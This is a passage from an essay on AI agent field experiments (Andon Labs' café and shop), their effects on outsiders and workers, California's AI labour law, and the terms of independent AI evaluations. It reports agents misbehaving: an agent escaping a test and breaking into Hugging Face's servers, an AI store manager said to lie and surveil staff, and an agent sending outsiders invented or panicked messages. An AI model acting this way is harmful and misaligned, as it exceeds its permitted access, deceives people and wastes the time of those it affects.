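Karakaya, an academic, was more worried about what happens without such correction. In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report, he warns that an agent's mistakes can harm people, businesses and the environment if a company overlooks them and lacks the right organisation around the agent. The café had Andon Labs' engineers and some attentive baristas to catch Mona's mistakes, but other employers might have neither.

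### Strangers who never agreed

The café's staff had chosen to work there, but Mona also took up the time of people outside the café. It applied to the Stockholm police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made mistakes with orders, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change them. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI, thinks it is unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people" in this way.

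Willison compares the café with the charity Sage's AI Village. In December 2025, AI Village's agents sent people unsolicited thank-you emails as an "act of kindness". One went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and he was furious. Willison considers the café's behaviour a good deal worse, since Pike could delete his email, while a supplier has to sort out a mistaken order and the police have to process an application.

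The Village's agents now need staff approval before they first contact a real person. Willison wants a similar rule for every experiment of this kind, with a human checking any outgoing action that affects other people.

Some research without consent is defensible, though university researchers usually need an ethics board's permission and have to explain why they can't do the study with consent. Economists have sent employers thousands of job applications from made-up people to find out whether employers discriminate by race. Telling the employers in advance would have ruined the studies, and the answers were important enough to justify wasting some of their time. Neither reason seems to apply to Mona's emails. Andon Labs did not need to surprise a supplier to find out that Mona panics about napkins, and that finding seems too minor to justify wasting the supplier's time.

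An agent that needs human permission to send an email is less autonomous, and autonomy is what Andon Labs wants to study. But the company could learn most of what it wants by saving the agent's emails instead of delivering them. It would lose only the replies. When a reply matters, as when a shop buys stock, the agent could say in its first message that it is an AI and give the address of a human who can deal with problems. The painter would then have known who the client was before designing anything.

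### Does familiarity lead to acceptance?

The most direct evidence that people get used to agents comes from Anthropic's second report on Project Vend, the shop in its own offices. While explaining why employees were trying to trick the agent less often, the company wrote that having an AI-run business there "had started to become surprisingly normal", and said this deserved more research.

This supports only a small part of the charge. The employees dealt with the agent almost every day for months, whereas most people will read about such a shop once or twice. The employees also work for an AI company, so few of them are likely to have strongly opposed agents beforehand. And people can get bored with something without approving of it. Someone can find it normal for a supermarket to replace cashiers with self-checkout machines and still dislike them.

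In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed that exposure alone can change how people feel about something. Participants saw nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times, and gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often. But they had no reason to like or dislike these things beforehand, while many people already have opinions about AI bosses.

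Research on moral judgment is more directly relevant to the charge. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted people headlines about corporate misconduct over about two weeks. Afterwards, people judged the misconduct they had read about repeatedly to be less unethical than misconduct that was new to them. If this applies to agents, each new story about an AI manager that spies on its staff could make readers slightly less bothered by the spying, even if every story is critical.

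None of this research followed people who had visited an AI-run shop or read about one, so it can't show that the experiments have made anyone more willing to accept AI managers. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision. Pew could ask the question again to see whether opinion has changed, but a change wouldn't show that the experiments caused it, because people have also started using AI themselves since then. Researchers could test the effect of news coverage more directly by sending one group of people a story about Andon Market every week for two months, sending another group unrelated business news, and then asking both whether they would work for an agent or let one spend their money.

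The reactions on record so far are mostly hostile. Petr Lebedev, the shop's first customer, told NBC News that he wanted technology that helped people flourish, "not technology that bosses them around in this dystopian economic hellscape". He still appreciated the shop for showing people what AI could do. A woman who runs the clinic across the street found the voice on the phone "too AI-y".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public database of harm from AI, has not treated the experiments as ordinary either. Its *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the shop's opening weeks as an "AI incident", meaning that harm has occurred. A second entry covers the dismissal.

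These entries are weaker evidence of harm than the label "incidents" suggests. Their summaries are AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official views. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) bases its classification on the money the shop lost, not on what happened to the worker. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) says that no direct harm has yet occurred, but its explanation of the classification refers to violations of labour rights. Still, the OECD hardly makes these businesses seem normal by listing them as incidents.

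Visible machines have provoked resistance before. Fortune's *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (2017) concerned a robot in the same city as Andon Market. People who had never thought about security robots could form an opinion once they saw one on the pavement.

The general public may be the wrong group to watch, though. A willing owner can let an agent manage a shop without public approval, and Andon Labs speaks to owners directly. Petersson told the executives at the *Fortune* conference that agents were already hiring staff and managing supply chains, and that he did not expect a future chief operating officer to have "that many colleagues". If such talks make AI managers seem like a reasonable purchase, the practice could spread while most people still dislike it. A survey of executives before and after the conference would have been more informative than a national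 poll.

### What happened to the debate in California

California lawmakers were already trying to limit automated management before Andon Market opened there, whereas the charge would lead one to expect agents to win acceptance while lawmakers were still catching up. State senator Jerry McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Andon Market opened six months after the veto.

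McNerney tried again in 2026 with a new version, SB 947. In early June, two months before Luna recommended the dismissal, Marr (2026) reported in *Punching In* that the state Senate had passed it. The dismissal then became part of the argument over the bill. California State Senate's *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on ‘robobosses’?*, an article reposted on McNerney's official page, linked the two in its headline and quoted him: "Nobody wants to be fired by a machine".

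Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, along with three other laws on AI at work. When an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Workers also have the right to know that AI was involved and to ask for the data, as California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* explains.

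This sequence counts against the idea that the experiments lulled people into acceptance, at least in California. The shop gave supporters of the bill a vivid example at a convenient time. But Andon Labs shouldn't be credited with the law, because unions had sponsored the bill, which was most of the way through the legislature before anyone lost a job. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over compliance costs and penalties, so the main resistance came from employers with ordinary commercial concerns.

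The dismissal at Andon Market might well have been legal under the new rules, since people reviewed Luna's recommendation and could check it against the attendance record. The rules cover only discipline and dismissal, so they would not have required Luna to tell applicants or a painter that it was an AI.

Most American workers have no such protection. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, calls the new laws among the only ones of their kind in the country. He quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who says there have been "literally no rules of the road" for employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That gap is hard to blame on agent experiments. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that managers were already asking AI whether to fire people, often without training or guidelines. Those managers did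 not need a famous shop to give them the idea, and their employees may never have learned that an AI was involved.

### "It just happens"

Andon Labs' founders defend the shop partly as a warning. Axel Backlund told NBC News that they wanted people to form an opinion on AI managers and decide "if it's something we even want". Petersson said the alternative was that "it just happens before anyone has had time to think about the consequences". This is a serious argument, because reporters can visit Andon Market and interview the staff, whereas the public can't see a manager's private chat with an AI about whom to fire.

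Some evidence suggests that agents will hire people whether or not Andon Labs runs experiments. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a commercial site where AI agents pay people for small tasks, such as checking that a shop's address exists or holding up a sign for a photograph. The site claims more than 776,000 sign-ups. That figure reflects interest in the idea but doesn't measure how much work there is, and the JURIST writer signed up mostly out of curiosity.

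Companies also abandon AI tools that don't work. Fortune (2026) reported that Starbucks had quietly retired an automated system for counting stock after complaints from baristas. A shift supervisor said the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". Agents could be abandoned for the same reason. Some form of AI management is very likely to spread, but employers, customers, unions and lawmakers can influence how fast and on what terms. Even if the trend were unstoppable, a company that sped it up by a few years would leave everyone else with less time to prepare.

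Andon Labs also has a stake in the trend. In April, Petersson told NBC News that "we're not trying to optimize to make this a thing". By September his company was offering outsiders Pion, its software for running businesses with agents. The company's Y Combinator profile calls the safety that comes from human oversight "a mirage". The founders may sincerely believe that agent-run organisations are coming and that a safety-minded company should build them first. But they would now benefit if that prediction came true, and customers who believe it have a reason to join Pion's waiting list.

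Anthropic would benefit too, since more agents running businesses would mean more sales of Claude. The charge fits the AI Village less well, because Sage has nothing to sell to a business that adopts agents, and many of its donors hoped that watching the agents would make people more cautious.

The best defence of the shop is that Andon Labs employs the staff itself, guarantees their pay and has humans review any dismissal. The company wrote in its launch statement, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. For now." The "for now" matters because the guarantee is cheap for a company with a handful of shop staff and a research budget, but would be much more expensive across thousands of businesses. The staff of a business on Pion would also presumably be employed by the customer rather than Andon Labs. So the protections that make the experiment fairly harmless to its workers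 may not carry over to the product that grew out of it.

Andon Labs could remove much of this doubt by making the protections a condition of using Pion. A customer whose agent hired people would have to name a human employer, tell applicants they were dealing with an AI, and have someone review any dismissal. California law already requires that review when an employer relies mainly on an agent's judgment.

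## Disclosure, publication rights and other limits on a sponsor's influence

California's new law protects people who work for an AI agent. Readers of reports about agents aren't covered, so they depend mostly on safeguards that sponsors and experimenters adopt voluntarily. Most of these safeguards were tried first in medicine, and experience there gives some idea of what each one can do.

### Naming the sponsor

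The easiest safeguard is to disclose who paid for an experiment and who supplied the model. Readers then know about a possible motive, but the motive can still affect the work, and disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

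Readers can also discount sponsored research too much. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in trials described as industry-funded, even when the methods were rigorous.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can also register a plan before they start, stating what they will measure and which result matters most. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines the effect of this in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

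In 2000 the government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare their outcomes in advance. All the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had. Before registration, researchers could measure several things and present whichever improved as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present those benefits as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful.

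But this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which left a new drug less room to help, and researchers may have tested the most promising drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift away from placebo comparisons as an explanation. They also found no link between industry co-sponsorship and favourable results, which suggests that researchers can be tempted by a good result even without a commercial sponsor.

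Some psychology journals review a study's plan and agree to publish it before anyone knows the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of 71 such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary studies. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, so the early agreement to publish probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

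A registered plan is of little use if nobody compares it with the published report. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine reported their outcomes properly. On average, each trial report added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

The plan should also include a stopping rule. Suppose a shop breaks even on average, and each week it is equally likely to make a given profit or an equal loss. Over 26 weeks, its running total has about an 85% chance of being positive at the end of at least one week, so an organiser who could stop at any time could usually announce a profit. Nof1 gave up this freedom in its trading contest by announcing the closing time in advance. A stopping rule doesn't help if an organiser opens five shops and writes about only one, but a public register of all five would.

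Registration is less suited to exploratory projects such as Anthropic's office shop, but Anthropic and Andon Labs could still have registered a final test in which the model, tools and measures stayed fixed.

Full logs let outsiders look for episodes that the organisers left out, as the AI Village's transcripts do. But few people will read thousands of hours of logs, and the organisers may have to remove customers' personal details. Logs of the agent's actions also don't record what staff said to each other before deciding to step in.

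### Who may publish

Sponsors can restrict publication without readers finding out. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) compared the plans of 44 Danish trials with the articles that resulted. Forty of the plans restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these conditions.

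AI evaluators have recently been more open about their terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but decides for itself which information falls within the categories it may redact.

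OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, covers agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Two of the four have described their terms in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

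| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two public reports | One report, on released models only |
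| What the company can cut | Sensitive information in predefined categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the evaluator explain the effect of cuts? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row matters a great deal because redactions described as "narrow" can remove a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that the redactions were important and list much of what was missing, so readers knew they were relying on METR's word for a good deal of the assessment.

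Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from a few exceptions marked in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. So a reader can't tell from the contract alone how free an evaluator is.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgment at all. She argues that the science of these risks is so young that auditors have few settled methods to apply, and that researchers can't develop standards from evidence they can't see.

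Still, freedom to publish has already led to public criticism that a company might have preferred to keep private. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, but METR published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had been wrong.

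Transluce faces a more serious restriction at OpenAI. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds a problem with one of these models, the company's overseers will have a chance to act, but the public won't learn of it from Transluce's report.

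Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

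The right to publish is also less useful if the evaluator has little access. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo's agreement at least allows it to explain such limits publicly.

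Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Publication rights can't solve either problem. However, METR disclosed the social ties itself, and its criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence that those ties haven't silenced it.

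All these agreements cover assessments of the risks of AI models. None of the agent field experiments, from Project Vend to Make Me a Million-Bench, appears to have published comparable terms. Such terms matter less for the AI Village, because it uses models that anyone can buy. The other experiments could borrow the questions about access, independence and transparency in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has also adopted it.

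### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator may also depend on what a company's staff are willing to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what they had shared.

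Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

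Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. An employee with good intentions can still reveal a secret that puts the company at risk, and a company can enforce a real policy selectively. The researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. It could have had that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them.

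If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the November agreements require the team to involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules prevent a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but they make it harder for an employee to raise a problem discreetly.

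A startup's shop experiment could have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An engineer might know, for example, that the team quietly stepped in to help the agent every Friday. The contract should specify, before the experiment starts, whether the engineer may tell an outside reviewer.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A month before publishing these criteria, it agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has a commercial relationship to protect.

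In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that pooled or government money would be better than paying evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a common fund that the leading developers would contribute to. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies.

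The best evidence for this kind of reform comes from a two-year randomized trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

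Because the plants were assigned at random, the new rules almost certainly caused the change. But the researchers introduced several rules together, so the trial can't show how much effect the pooled money had by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than an account of six months in a shop. A common fund for AI evaluation would probably work best if the fund, not the developer, chose the evaluator and paid someone to repeat part of the work.

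### What US law could require

Some limits apply even if a sponsor has promised nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against advertising that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Under its Endorsement Guides, an advertiser should disclose any connection with an endorser that consumers wouldn't expect and that could affect their trust in the endorsement.

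In one example in the FTC's guides, a drug company pays much of the cost of a study that an outside organisation designs and runs, then advertises the findings. The company should disclose the payment even though it didn't control the research. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised an evaluator's test result might have to disclose that it paid for the test. The guides aren't binding law, so the FTC would still have to show that the advertisement was deceptive.

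Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing because its developers had trained it for academic text. A company that used a simulated shop's revenue to promise profits in real shops could face similar action.

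The law gives more protection to research than to advertisements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a company's false-advertising claim over a journal article about competing drugs, although a competitor had sponsored the research. The court treated the article's conclusions as part of a scientific debate. A post on a developer's website, next to a button for buying the model, would probably get less protection.

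Statements to investors come under Rule 10b-5, which forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about important facts in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private startups. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that private investors can't sue under this part of the rule over pure silence. A startup could therefore say nothing about its shop's accounts. But if it told investors that the shop was profitable, it might also have to tell them that it hadn't counted rent and wages.

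Claims about autonomy carry a similar risk. In 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. They alleged that he had claimed AI was completing customers' purchases automatically when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. An organiser who describes an agent as running a business by itself should therefore know how often people stepped in.

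Neither body of law requires a balanced account of an experiment. A vague forecast is hard to prove false, and a small shop's losses may be too minor to matter to a large company's investors. The FTC also has little authority over genuine charities such as Sage.

### A report on an invented shop

Suppose a developer called Alder pays a startup called Birch to have Alder's agent run a stationery shop. With all these safeguards in place, Birch's report would have to state facts like these:

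- Alder paid Birch $200,000 and donated $12,000 of computing. It also buys other tests from Birch.
- Alder proposed a shop as the task. Birch designed the trial and wrote the report.
- Alder could remove trade secrets and security details within 14 days, but could not block publication. It removed one passage, which didn't affect the conclusions.
- Birch's staff could speak freely to an outside reviewer, whose comments appear in full at the end.
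- Birch registered its plan before opening. The main measure was profit after all costs, and the second was the share of promises to customers that the agent kept.
- The trial would end after 26 weeks, or sooner if the money ran out or someone was in danger. It lasted 26 weeks.
- A human manager ran a similar shop with the same budget. A coin toss decided which shop got the agent, and Birch ran no other trials.
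- The report gives the exact model, prompt and tools. Birch changed the prompt in week 9 and reports the results before and after separately.
- Birch's staff intervened 212 times, which took 90 hours, and stopped 31 purchases.
- The agent's shop took $52,000 and spent $26,000 on goods, $29,000 on wages, $15,000 on rent and $12,000 on computing at the normal price. It lost $30,000, while the human manager's shop lost $21,000.
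- The agent kept 51 of its 60 promises of a refund. It told every job applicant and supplier that it was an AI, and gave them a human contact.
- Anyone can download the logs, with personal details removed. Birch published a digital fingerprint of each day's log at the time, so that outsiders can detect later changes.

Alder could still truthfully advertise that its agent sold $52,000 of stationery in six months. But a journalist could find in a few minutes that the agent's shop lost money and that the human manager's shop lost less. The journalist should also notice that the agent and the human each ran only one shop, so the $9,000 difference could be due to location or luck.

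Anthropic's reports on its office shop leave out several of these items, including the fee, the publication terms and a full list of costs. Most would take little work to add, because organisers already know who paid, what the contract allows and when they changed the prompt. The second shop is expensive, but an organiser who can't afford one could say that the trial has no comparison.

Even a complete report wouldn't show what Birch might have studied with a different funder. Alder proposed a shop, and Birch had no reason to suggest an advice line for tenants if it wanted the contract. Disclosure and registration come too late to change that choice, but a pooled fund might change it by inviting proposals from tenants' groups as well as developers.
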